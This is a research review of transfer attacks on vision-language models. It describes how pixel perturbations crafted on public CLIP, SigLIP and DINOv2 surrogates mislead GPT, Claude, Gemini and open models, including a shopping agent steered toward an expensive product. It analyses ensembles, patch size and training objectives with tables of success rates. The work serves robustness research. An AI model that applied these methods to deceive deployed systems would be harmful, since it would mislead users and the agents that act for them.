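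Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so their paper doesn't validate the proposal. They cite the earlier study as evidence that CKA can help estimate attack success, but that study examined convolutional networks, an older design than the Vision Transformers in most CLIP surrogates. Testing attacks from a varied set of surrogates is sensible even if CKA is a poor way to choose them.

Fixed cut-offs are a particular problem because uncorrected CKA increases with network width. By the rough formula for unrelated networks, CKA on 1,024 images reaches 0.55 at a width of about 1,250, so two unrelated wide encoders could count as highly similar. The cut-offs would need a correction for chance.

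Attacks can also succeed when the similarity score is low. They transferred well between some pairs of dissimilar language models, and random forests were easier to mislead than near-copies of the surrogate. Low-similarity surrogates are therefore still worth including in a test, and developers shouldn't assume that they pose a weaker threat.

### The missing comparison across encoder sizes

Of the measures in these studies, gradient similarity has the strongest evidence for images, especially when combined with smoothness. Even under favourable conditions, with small classifiers and known targets, the two together left 8% to 31% of the variation unexplained. Evidence from language models supports the neighbour score, but none of these studies tests it against transfer between image encoders. CKA has the weakest evidence, since the proposal to use it relies on earlier work with a different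 kind of network.

None of these studies measures both similarity on clean images and attack transfer across contrastive encoders of different sizes. The closest result is for Qwen-VL, whose encoder is a CLIP model much larger than the ViT-L/14 surrogate. The attack on standard CLIP barely affected Qwen-VL. But this is only one pair of encoders, their training may differ as well as their size, and Mei and colleagues didn't measure how similar they were.

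A proper test would use encoders of several sizes that share their training data and objective. For every pair, researchers would measure the neighbour score on photographs, the cosine between the input gradients, and the transfer of feature-matching attacks in both directions. They would also need to measure the length of each encoder's gradient, because a larger encoder could become both more similar to a small surrogate and less sensitive to small changes in the input. Attacks from the small surrogate could then become less effective even if the representations converged.

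## Three CLIP encoders tested against fifteen multimodal models

In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues published what they believe is the largest test of this kind by number of targets. They kept three CLIP surrogates fixed and varied the target, then repeated the attack on three of the targets with only one surrogate. They didn't measure representational similarity, so their study can't supply the missing comparison across encoder sizes. But the drop in success after removing two surrogates gives some indication of how much a single public encoder has in common with a commercial model.

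### From one surrogate to three

The first attacks of this type used a single surrogate model against open models. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested their method, AttackVLM, at a budget of 8/255, using CLIP text encoders to score how closely each target's answer matched the intended caption. Transfer alone raised BLIP-2's average score from 0.452 to 0.543. LLaVA's rose only from 0.388 to 0.400, although LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder. Later that year, Dong and colleagues used several surrogates to attack Google's Bard chatbot and misled it on 22% of image descriptions, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported a 95% success rate against GPT-4o. Its method, M-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders and matches parts of the altered image to the chosen image,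 rather than only the whole image. AttackVLM, using any one of these encoders, succeeded 0–2% of the time against GPT-4o and the paper's other two targets, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

Yuan and colleagues used the same three encoders as M-Attack (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-g/14). Their method, FRA-Attack, puts more weight on how an image's patches differ from one another. It also filters the encoders' gradients to remove fine detail that is likely specific to one encoder.

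### Results on commercial models

Yuan and colleagues paired each of their 1,000 photographs with a random one from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and used the same pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255 for every target. The fifteen targets comprise twelve models from seven vendors, three of which appear a second time with reasoning switched on. GPT-4o scored the targets' descriptions, with the usual cut-off of 0.5 for success.

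The table gives success rates at that cut-off and at three others.

| Target | Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | M-Attack | 55.4% | 23.4% | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | FRA-Attack | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | M-Attack | 80.5% | 49.2% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | FRA-Attack | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | M-Attack | 67.2% | 26.8% | 13.8% | 1.1% |
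| Gemini 3 Flash | FRA-Attack | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

The judge's instructions define scores of 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar" and scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with details missing or a different perspective. The attack therefore often changes the main subject the target describes, but rarely makes the target describe the chosen picture closely. Keyword counts show a similar pattern. Under FRA-Attack, 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions contained at least one of the chosen picture's keywords, but only 28% contained all of them.

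Li and colleagues used the 0.3 cut-off for their 95%, so the fair comparison is with the first column. By that measure, M-Attack's success rate with the same three surrogates fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 55% on GPT-5.4. On Anthropic's models it rose, from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81% on Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier figures come from only 100 images, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

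Using several surrogates isn't enough by itself for an attack to transfer. Yuan and colleagues also tried four older attacks, including AttackVLM and the one from the Bard study. Three of these attacks normally use several encoders, but all four succeeded on at most 1% of images against each of the six commercial models with reasoning off. Li and colleagues likewise found that most attacks failed when they matched only whole images, even with all three encoders.

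### Reasoning modes and open models

Switching on reasoning barely changed the results. FRA-Attack succeeded on 46.1% of images against GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 44.5% without. The rates were 74.0% and 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 51.0% and 50.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These differences are within the two or three points by which repeated runs varied. Li and colleagues had found the same with older models and suggested that the reasoning happens only in text, while both modes share the same vision components. If the encoder's output resembles that of a skier, further reasoning won't recover the original photograph. The results fit the view that the attack works through the encoder, though they don't show which properties of the encoder matter.

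The open models allow a comparison across encoder families:

| Target | Encoder family | M-Attack | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | AIMv2 | 62.2% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SigLIP-2 | 59.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | SigLIP-2 | 52.6% | 77.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | SigLIP, trained further | 39.4% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | CLIP-style | 36.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | SigLIP | 18.9% | 28.0% |

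The models' order doesn't follow how closely their encoders resemble CLIP. The attack worked best on the model that uses AIMv2, an Apple encoder trained to predict image patches and caption words in sequence rather than by contrastive learning. Llama's CLIP-style encoder was the second hardest to mislead. Yuan and colleagues take the results as a sign that their method isn't tied to one kind of encoder. But the models also differ in resolution, further training and how they connect the encoder to the language model, so comparing six of them can't isolate the effect of encoder family.

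Gemma 3 has the lowest rate, 28%, but even that is probably too high, and real transfer may be well below it. The four older attacks succeeded on at most 2% of images against every other open model, but on 9–16% against Gemma. At the strictest cut-off, AttackVLM scored 10.0% on Gemma and FRA-Attack 9.5%. An attack that almost always fails against the other open models is unlikely to make Gemma describe the target image almost perfectly. More plausibly, some of Gemma's descriptions are similar whatever the image, which the judge would count as success.

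Yuan and colleagues do not explain Gemma's low rate. They call it the only exception to transfer across encoder families and refer readers to an appendix, but the cross-reference is broken and none of the appendices discusses it.

### What happens with one surrogate

The most informative experiment for the convergence explanation is a small one in which Yuan and colleagues replaced the three surrogates with ViT-B/16 alone and attacked the same three commercial models again.

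| Target | M-Attack, three surrogates | M-Attack, ViT-B/16 alone | FRA-Attack, three surrogates | FRA-Attack, ViT-B/16 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 2% | 44.5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 1% | 76.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 2% | 50.8% | 14% |

The single-surrogate rates are all whole percentages, which suggests that this test used 100 image pairs, like the paper's other side experiments, rather than the full 1,000. With 100 pairs, a measured 6% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, and a measured 23% with a true rate between about 15% and 32%. Even so, the drop from the three-surrogate rates is much too large to be sampling error.

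One surrogate did not work nearly as well as three, which suggests that commercial encoders have not converged with public ones closely enough for any public encoder to stand in for them. ViT-B/16 seems to share little with these targets that a targeted attack can use, at least with current methods, though FRA-Attack's 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that there is some.

When Li and colleagues removed the other surrogates in 2025, M-Attack's success fell by about 40%, compared with more than 90% on all three targets in the 2026 test. Li and colleagues' looser cut-off probably explains part of the difference. A single CLIP encoder may also have been a better surrogate for the models of early 2025 than for those of 2026, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

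### Why several surrogates can find a shared direction

The benefit of several surrogates is older than multimodal models. Gu and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that attacking a group of image classifiers together improved transfer, at a higher computing cost. The first-order rule gives a reason. Suppose that every encoder's input gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all encoders and a private part, and that the private parts are at right angles to the common part and to one another. If any two encoders' gradients have a cosine of ρ, the average gradient of *m* surrogates has this cosine with the gradient of a new target:

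$$\cos\theta_m=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/m}}$$

Averaging leaves the common part intact, while the private parts partly cancel. For ρ = 0.1:

| Surrogates | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 |

This is a rough calculation, not a result from any of the studies, and real encoders won't split so neatly. It suggests that using several surrogates can help a lot even when any two encoders have little in common. Going from one surrogate to three improves the alignment by only about 60%, but success rates can rise much more steeply, because an attack succeeds only if it reaches the threshold at which the target changes its description. Many of the images that failed with ViT-B/16 alone may have been just below that threshold.

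Yuan and colleagues similarly attribute their method's gains partly to differences among the three surrogates, and warn that filtering the gradient doesn't bring the same improvement with only one surrogate. Jia and colleagues also attribute the limited success of earlier attacks partly to features specific to the surrogates.

### The third surrogate is not small

The largest of the three surrogate encoders, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters, more than twice as many as the encoders in two of the targets, Gemma 3 and the largest Qwen3-VL. The other two surrogates, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, have just under 90 million each. The results are therefore only partly what people often describe, which is attacks made with small public encoders succeeding against huge commercial models.

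This makes the single-surrogate test harder to interpret. Keeping only ViT-B/16 removes both the agreement among encoders and the one large encoder. Success could have fallen because a shared direction matters, or because ViT-g/14 resembles the targets more closely and had produced most of the success. Running FRA-Attack with ViT-g/14 alone would help to separate these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues report a single-encoder result only for ViT-B/16. Li and colleagues did test ViT-g/14 alone, with AttackVLM, and the attack succeeded no more than 2% of the time. AttackVLM failed with every encoder, though, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of size.

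The encoders also divide an image into different numbers of patches. At the resolution Yuan and colleagues used, ViT-B/32 uses 49, ViT-B/16 uses 196 and ViT-g/14 uses 256. Li and colleagues argue that encoders with small patches add fine detail to the changes, while those with large patches preserve overall structure. On this view, the three encoders help both because they agree and because they complement each other.

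Some later attacks use a larger and more varied set of surrogates. The method in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* adds DINOv2 and a small InternVL3 model to the three CLIP encoders. At a cut-off of 0.8, it succeeded on 18–54% of images against six commercial models, compared with 2–22% for M-Attack. The method also matches features differently, so the extra surrogates may not explain the improvement.

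### One perturbation from as many as 64 encoders

If a shared direction explains the transfer, each added surrogate should improve it, but by less each time. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 64 CLIP encoders. It searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that disrupts any image, with a budget of 12/255. At each step, the method picks a few encoders from the pool, favouring those the current pattern disrupts least.

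The targets were nine CLIP-type encoders outside the pool, including SigLIP and some very large ones, and four open multimodal models. The attack was untargeted. The figures are the percentage of normal performance that each target lost. They are averaged over eight classification datasets for the encoders and measured on captions for the multimodal models.

| Encoders in the pool | Nine unseen encoders | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
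|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 34.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 52.9 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 53.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 64.1 |

On the nine encoders, the first 16 surrogates produced most of the gain and the last 32 added only two points, which roughly matches the calculation. The captioning losses levelled off less clearly. A few other results don't fit the trend. For MiniGPT-4 on questions from blind users, for example, 64 encoders did slightly worse than one.

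The variety of encoders in the pool seems to matter more than the rule for choosing among them. With 16 encoders, picking at random at each step gave an average loss of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full method and 48.4% for a single encoder. Huang and colleagues describe random selection as significantly worse than the full method, but it achieved about nine-tenths of the full method's improvement over a single encoder. Using one encoder from the pool at each step also did about as well as using all 16.

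A universal perturbation can't rely on the peculiarities of one photograph, and the targets' encoders weren't in the pool, so the pattern must exploit something that many CLIP encoders have in common. It is less clear whether other kinds of encoder share it, because all nine encoders belong to the CLIP family and the multimodal models use encoders of the same type. The patterns also depend on training data, since encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that looked like those images. This suggests that the common structure comes from shared training rather than capability.

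A single surrogate reduced the unseen encoders' accuracy by almost half, far better than in the attacks on commercial models, partly because an untargeted attack has an easier goal. The conclusion that a single encoder shares little with the targets therefore applies to attacks that try to control the targets' answers, not to attacks that only degrade them. Huang and colleagues' main results cover only open models, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports that universal perturbations aimed at a chosen description also transfer to commercial ones.

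### A shared direction or a faint drawing

Using several surrogates might also help by making the changes look more like the chosen picture. Zhao and colleagues magnified the changes from their attack tenfold and found nothing recognizable in them, and a captioning model didn't detect the intended content either. Li and colleagues, using three encoders and twice the perturbation budget, found recognizable details of the chosen picture in their changes but almost none in AttackVLM's. Huang and colleagues' universal patterns also became clearer to people as the pool of surrogates grew, and clearer patterns did more damage.

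An encoder may not detect what people see in a pattern. Many of the universal patterns resembled buildings, but CLIP encoders associated them with unrelated things, including cheese. People and encoders should interpret an ordinary faint drawing in roughly the same way.

The effect of blurring also counts against the idea that the attack simply draws an object into the image. Yuan and colleagues slightly blurred 100 altered images before showing them to the targets. The blur removes about two thirds of the contrast from a checkerboard of single pixels but barely changes larger shapes. FRA-Attack's success fell to 3% on GPT-5.4, 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 22% on Gemini 3 Flash. A drawing of a bus or a kite would survive that blur, so much of the attack's effect must depend on very fine detail. JPEG compression at a common quality setting also discards some fine detail but didn't reduce the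 success rates, so the attack doesn't depend equally on every kind of fine detail.

Success also depends strongly on the perturbation budget. Across the same three models, FRA-Attack's average success rate on 100 pairs was 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. A faint drawing would become easier to detect as its contrast increased, and the first-order rule also predicts that larger changes have a larger effect, so this increase is consistent with both explanations.

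## Where transfer drops: encoder family, training objective and patch size

A high success rate can have several causes, because a surrogate and its target may share weights, training data, an objective and a patch size. A drop in transfer can be more informative, because if it occurs when only one of these properties changes, that property matters. Three studies from 2026 changed either the surrogate or the target encoder, though they rarely changed only one property at a time.

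### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Attacks should transfer to | Attacks should fail on |
|---|---|---|
| The target contains CLIP or a descendant of it | Encoders that started from CLIP's weights or learned to copy its outputs | Encoders trained independently |
| Similar data taught both encoders the same fragile features | Encoders trained on similar pictures | Encoders trained on very different pictures |
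| Both encoders had the same training objective | Contrastive encoders, whatever their data | Encoders trained without captions, such as DINOv2 |
| Capable encoders converge in general | Capable encoders, whatever their training | Weak encoders |

The idea of fragile features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is any number *f*(*x*) that a network can compute from an image *x*. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ:

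$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad\text{robustly useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. An example might be a faint texture that distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs, but that a small change can reverse.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each picture with that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to mislead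 with attacks designed against the original network, as expected if both networks use the same fragile features.

Those networks were classifiers trained on labelled images. CLIP learns to match images to captions, and the fragile features useful for that task may depend on the training objective as well as the images, so the data and objective explanations overlap.

### Targets with and without the surrogate's encoder

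In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted attacks on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and tested them on six open models. Their method concentrates the changes on the parts of a photograph that its caption mentions. The budget of 8/255 is an average over the image, so some pixels can change by more.

The table gives the share of captions that a judge model rejected as descriptions of the original photograph, and the error rates on CIFAR-10 images before and after the attack.

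| Target | Encoder | Captions rejected | Errors, clean images | Errors, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 54.0% | 99.6% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 17.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own Vision Transformer | 39.0% | 9.6% | 51.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 28.4% | 84.0% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 13.4% | 54.6% |

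The attack worked almost every time on OpenFlamingo, which contains the surrogate's encoder. It succeeded much less often on LLaVA, although LLaVA's encoder has the same name. Resolution may explain the difference. LLaVA's 576 patches correspond to images 336 pixels wide, and OpenAI trained a separate version of ViT-L/14 for that size. The standard version takes 224-pixel images. If the surrogate was the standard version, LLaVA's encoder was a closely related model rather than the same one. OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model, which misclassifies more than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images.

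If descent from CLIP helps the attack transfer, it should transfer next best to BLIP-2. BLIP-2's EVA-CLIP encoder grew out of EVA, which was trained to predict OpenAI CLIP's features for hidden parts of an image. The captioning results don't support this prediction, since the attack did no better on BLIP-2 than on InternVL3 or Qwen2.5-VL. The classification results do support it, because the attack changed at least 78% of BLIP-2's correct answers to wrong ones, compared with at most about 70% of LLaVA's.

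This reversal makes any ranking of encoder families uncertain. It fits the finding by Ciernik and colleagues that similarities between models trained on captions vary from one image set to another, but it could also arise because the two tasks use the encoder's output differently. A third task, answering questions about text in photographs, is even less informative because Kimi-VL's errors rose from 8% to between 51% and 56% under all eight attacks in the study, whether weak or strong. Almost any disturbance seems to make the text hard to read.

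### The same target with different surrogates

Zhang and colleagues also kept LLaVA as the target and changed the surrogate. The table includes the older attack from the Bard study, which allows a fairer comparison of surrogates because it uses only image features. The new method also uses caption text, which DINOv2 can't process.

| Surrogate | Grounding-Driven Attack | Attack from the Bard study |
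|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 38.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 21.0% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| DINOv2-Base | 19.6% | 16.4% |

Even the DINOv2 figures probably overstate transfer. Five CLIP models scored how well LLaVA's captions matched the original photographs. The average was 0.315 for clean images and 0.316 after either DINOv2 attack, so by this measure the attacks did not make the captions worse. The judge would presumably have rejected many of the same captions without any attack, so LLaVA's baseline rejection rate is near 16–20%, not zero.

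SigLIP was about as good a surrogate as ViT-B/16, which OpenAI trained on the same data as ViT-L/14. A shared training objective therefore explains the transfer here better than shared data or lineage. DINOv2's failure as a surrogate also supports this explanation, and it is evidence against general convergence because DINOv2 is a capable encoder. But DINOv2 was trained on different images as well as without captions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

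Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer is also weak because encoders concentrate on different parts of an image. They compared the 20% of patches ranked highest in each model's attention map, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random sets would score about 0.11 (4% of patches divided by 36%). LLaVA scored 0.112 with ViT-L/14 and 0.109 with ViT-B/16. Both scores are about what chance would produce, so these maps can't explain why ViT-L/14 was by far the better surrogate.

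GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are unlikely to contain an unmodified ViT-L/14, a public CLIP encoder. If they did, an attack on that encoder alone should work nearly as well as it did on OpenFlamingo, but at a budget of 16/255 it succeeded at most about 20% of the time. With three CLIP surrogates and a technique that makes attacks less dependent on exact pixel positions, the success rates at 8/255 were 80% on GPT-4o and 67% on Gemini. A change of resolution could hide a ViT-L/14, as may have happened with LLaVA, and either model could still use an encoder descended from CLIP.

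### The April 2026 probe of four encoders

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) studied AI shopping agents that choose products from a screenshot. They altered the picture of an expensive product by at most 8/255 so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item would choose the expensive one. The attack steers the agent's answer and moves the picture's embedding towards those of cheap goods. In a side experiment, they compared the attack's success across four vision encoders.

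| Target's encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

Qian and Kang call the probe preliminary and warn against treating its values as definitive estimates for different encoders. The encoders differ in size, data and objective at the same time. ViT-L/14 has about 300 million parameters and SigLIP-SO400M about 400 million, while the other two have 8 billion and 6 billion. All four had contrastive training on captioned images at some stage, so comparing them can't properly test the effect of the training objective.

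The 82% probably measures success against a model the attack was computed on, not transfer. It equals the paper's figure for an agent built on Qwen-VL, one of the attack's two surrogate models. Qwen-VL's encoder is also a larger CLIP model than ViT-L/14, so the ViT-L/14 label is doubtful. The drop from 82% to about 45% may therefore reflect the difference between attacking a surrogate and attacking any other model. Separating this from the effect of encoder family would require testing the attack on a CLIP-based model that wasn't used to compute it.

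Each test offered only two products, so an agent picking at random would choose the expensive one about half the time. The three lower rates are close to half, so the attack may have kept these agents from comparing prices without making the expensive product look cheap. Random noise of the same size misled an agent in only 7% of tests, so the pattern of the changes mattered.

The order of the three lower rates is consistent with how closely each encoder is related to CLIP, with EVA-CLIP the closest. But the gaps are small, and encoder family alone predicts transfer poorly elsewhere. In Yuan and colleagues' study, success rates varied widely even among targets with SigLIP-type encoders, and the rate for Gemma 3 was far below the others.

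### Why the patch grid matters for small changes

A Vision Transformer's square patches lie on a fixed grid, whatever the image shows. The encoder multiplies the pixel values $x_i$ of each square by the same learned matrix *E*, and later layers receive only the result $z_i$. If *F* is the attacker's score and $g_i$ its gradient with respect to $z_i$, then

$$z_i = E\,x_i,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=E^\top g_i$$

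The input gradient inside every patch is therefore a weighted sum of the same few hundred patterns, the rows of *E*, aligned to the patch's edges. An encoder with a different patch size has different patterns, and they begin and end at different pixels.

An invented example shows why shifting the patch grid affects an attack more than a photograph. Suppose one row of *E* is (+1, −1, +1, −1) across four neighbouring pixels. Adding ε times this pattern to the image raises the encoder's response by 4ε. If the grid shifts by one pixel and the pattern continues, the same change lowers the response by 4ε. In a smooth part of a photograph with brightness values of 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104, the response is −2 both before and after the shift.

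Real encoders show the same sensitivity. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces M-Attack-V2, compared a Vision Transformer's input gradients for two overlapping crops of the same picture. When the overlap was less than 80% of the crops' combined area, the cosine similarity between the gradients in the overlap was below 0.1, even though the crops had similar embeddings. A ResNet-50, which slides small filters across the image instead of dividing it into large squares, had much more consistent gradients.

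Similarity scores on clean images use only the embeddings, so they can be high for two encoders with different patch grids. DINOv2 has 14-pixel patches and CLIP ViT-B/16 has 16-pixel ones, but they still shared many nearest neighbours in Koepke and colleagues' test. None of these studies measures how much patch size alone affects that overlap.

### Patch size compared with data and objective

To choose surrogates for M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with each of ten encoders and scored the results on the other nine. The table shows results for five of the ten targets. "OpenAI" and "LAION" refer to each CLIP encoder's training data.

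| Surrogate | OpenAI L/14 | OpenAI B/16 | OpenAI B/32 | LAION B/32 | DINOv2-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14 | – | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| LAION, 14-pixel patches | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| OpenAI B/16 | 0.44 | – | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| LAION B/16 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.37 | 0.55 | – | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.58 | – | 0.18 |
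| DINOv2-Small | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.23 | – |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The scores have no stated unit but are probably cosine similarities between the altered image and the chosen one. Encoders differ in the similarity they assign to unrelated images, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

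The columns for 32-pixel patches come closest to a controlled comparison. When the target was OpenAI B/32, LAION B/32 scored 0.58 and OpenAI B/16 scored 0.37. When the target was LAION B/32, OpenAI B/32 scored 0.49 and LAION B/16 scored 0.34. The B/16 and B/32 encoders are almost the same size, so patch size clearly mattered more than training data here.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer between patch sizes is hardest. Their scores support this only for transfer from smaller patches to larger ones. Attacks from encoders with smaller patches did poorly on encoders with 32-pixel patches, but attacks from the 32-pixel encoders worked on OpenAI B/16 almost as well as attacks from LAION B/16 did. A coarse pattern covers several small patches and may still work in them, while fine detail can cancel out within a large patch.

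Changing the training objective could reduce transfer even more than changing the patch size. DINOv2-Base has 14-pixel patches, like the two CLIP encoders at the top of the table, but those encoders scored only 0.13 and 0.24 against it, while DINOv2-Small scored 0.45. This supports the objective explanation, but the DINOv2 encoders also share an ancestor, because the smaller ones were trained to imitate the largest.

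Zhao and colleagues excluded DINOv2-Large and BLIP-2 as surrogates because of poor transfer. The two encoders averaged 0.29 and 0.32 over all targets, compared with 0.40 for the best encoder, LAION B/32. But OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a popular surrogate in other studies, averaged 0.30. The two smaller DINOv2 encoders averaged 0.36 and 0.37, level with several CLIP encoders, though attacks on other DINOv2 encoders raised those averages.

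### When encoders trained without captions mislead commercial models

Zhao and colleagues then ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of surrogates that had the same patch size. They used 100 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and the looser success cut-off of 0.3.

| Surrogate pair | Patch size | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |
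| Two CLIP encoders | 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Attacks made with two encoders never trained on captions misled GPT-4o nearly as often as attacks made with two CLIP encoders. This is the strongest evidence in these studies against explanations that depend entirely on CLIP's weights or its objective. It also conflicts with the finding that DINOv2 attacks failed on LLaVA, though those attacks used one surrogate, a smaller budget and a different goal.

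Patch size made a large difference to attack success on Claude 3.7. The two pairs with 14-pixel patches almost always failed, regardless of training objective, while the pair with 32-pixel patches succeeded 70% of the time. Claude's encoder may use large patches, or the system may shrink images first and lose fine detail. General convergence doesn't predict this pattern, because it concerns what encoders represent, not how they divide an image.

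Some of the transfer from DINOv2 to GPT-4o could occur because the attack adds a faint drawing of the chosen picture to the image. Zhao and colleagues report that successful attacks contained clearer shapes from the chosen picture. But Claude 3.7 should then also have detected a drawing produced by two very different pairs of encoders, and it almost never did.

Mixing patch sizes combined the strengths of the pairs. Adding an encoder with 14-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches to the 32-pixel pair raised success to 99% on GPT-4o and 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little change on Claude 3.7. Adding DINOv2-Base and the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B to these four CLIP encoders raised success from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Other families therefore seem to contribute something that the four CLIP encoders lack, but the size of the gain is uncertain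 because the paper gives two different success rates for the same four surrogates, both 60% and 68% on GPT-6 Astra and both 58% and 76% on the related GPT-6 Luna.

Either shared fragile features or general convergence could explain why attacks transfer from DINOv2. DINOv2 learned without captions but still from web photographs, so it may have picked up the same fragile features as CLIP, or it may have reached a similar representation because it is capable. Huang and colleagues' universal patterns resembled the surrogates' training images, which supports an explanation based on data. A direct test would use equally capable encoders with the same patch size, trained on very different kinds of pictures. Attacks should still transfer between them if convergence is the cause, but most should fail if the cause is shared fragile features.

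## Whether larger frontier encoders will be easier or harder to attack

A larger encoder could resemble small public encoders more closely and still be harder to attack with them. Attack success also depends on which surrogates attackers use and on how much small pixel changes alter the larger encoder's output. Between 2025 and 2026, the same attack became much less successful on OpenAI's models and much more successful on Anthropic's, so tests on commercial models don't support a single forecast.

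### What the first-order rule predicts

Under the first-order rule, the ratio of an attack's effect on the target to its effect on the surrogate is the cosine between the two models' input gradients times the ratio of the target gradient's length to the surrogate gradient's. Convergence could raise the cosine, but it doesn't directly affect the lengths.

Suppose that attackers keep using one small surrogate while the targets grow. In Huh and colleagues' study, capable models resembled one another and weak ones were scattered, so a growing target could move closer to other large encoders without moving closer to the surrogate. To see the limit, divide each gradient into a part common to capable encoders and a private part at right angles to everything else. If the common part makes up a fraction *a* of the surrogate gradient's squared length and a fraction *b* of the target's, then

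$$\cos\theta=\sqrt{ab}$$

| Surrogate's common fraction *a* | Target's common fraction *b* | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

With *a* fixed at 0.1, the cosine can't exceed 0.32, however far the target converges. This calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that the small surrogate already partly follows the direction that large encoders share. If large encoders converge on details that a small one never learns, the cosine could fall as the target grows.

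Larger surrogates raise the upper limit on transfer. The cosine quadruples when both fractions rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Attackers could already switch to larger surrogates, since public encoders with 6 and 8 billion parameters exist. Transfer should then increase with size, provided that large encoders also respond similarly to altered images.

Lower sensitivity in the target can cancel any of these gains. In the following invented example, sensitivity is the length of the target's gradient relative to the surrogate's.

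| Case | Cosine | Target's sensitivity | Effect on target ÷ effect on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
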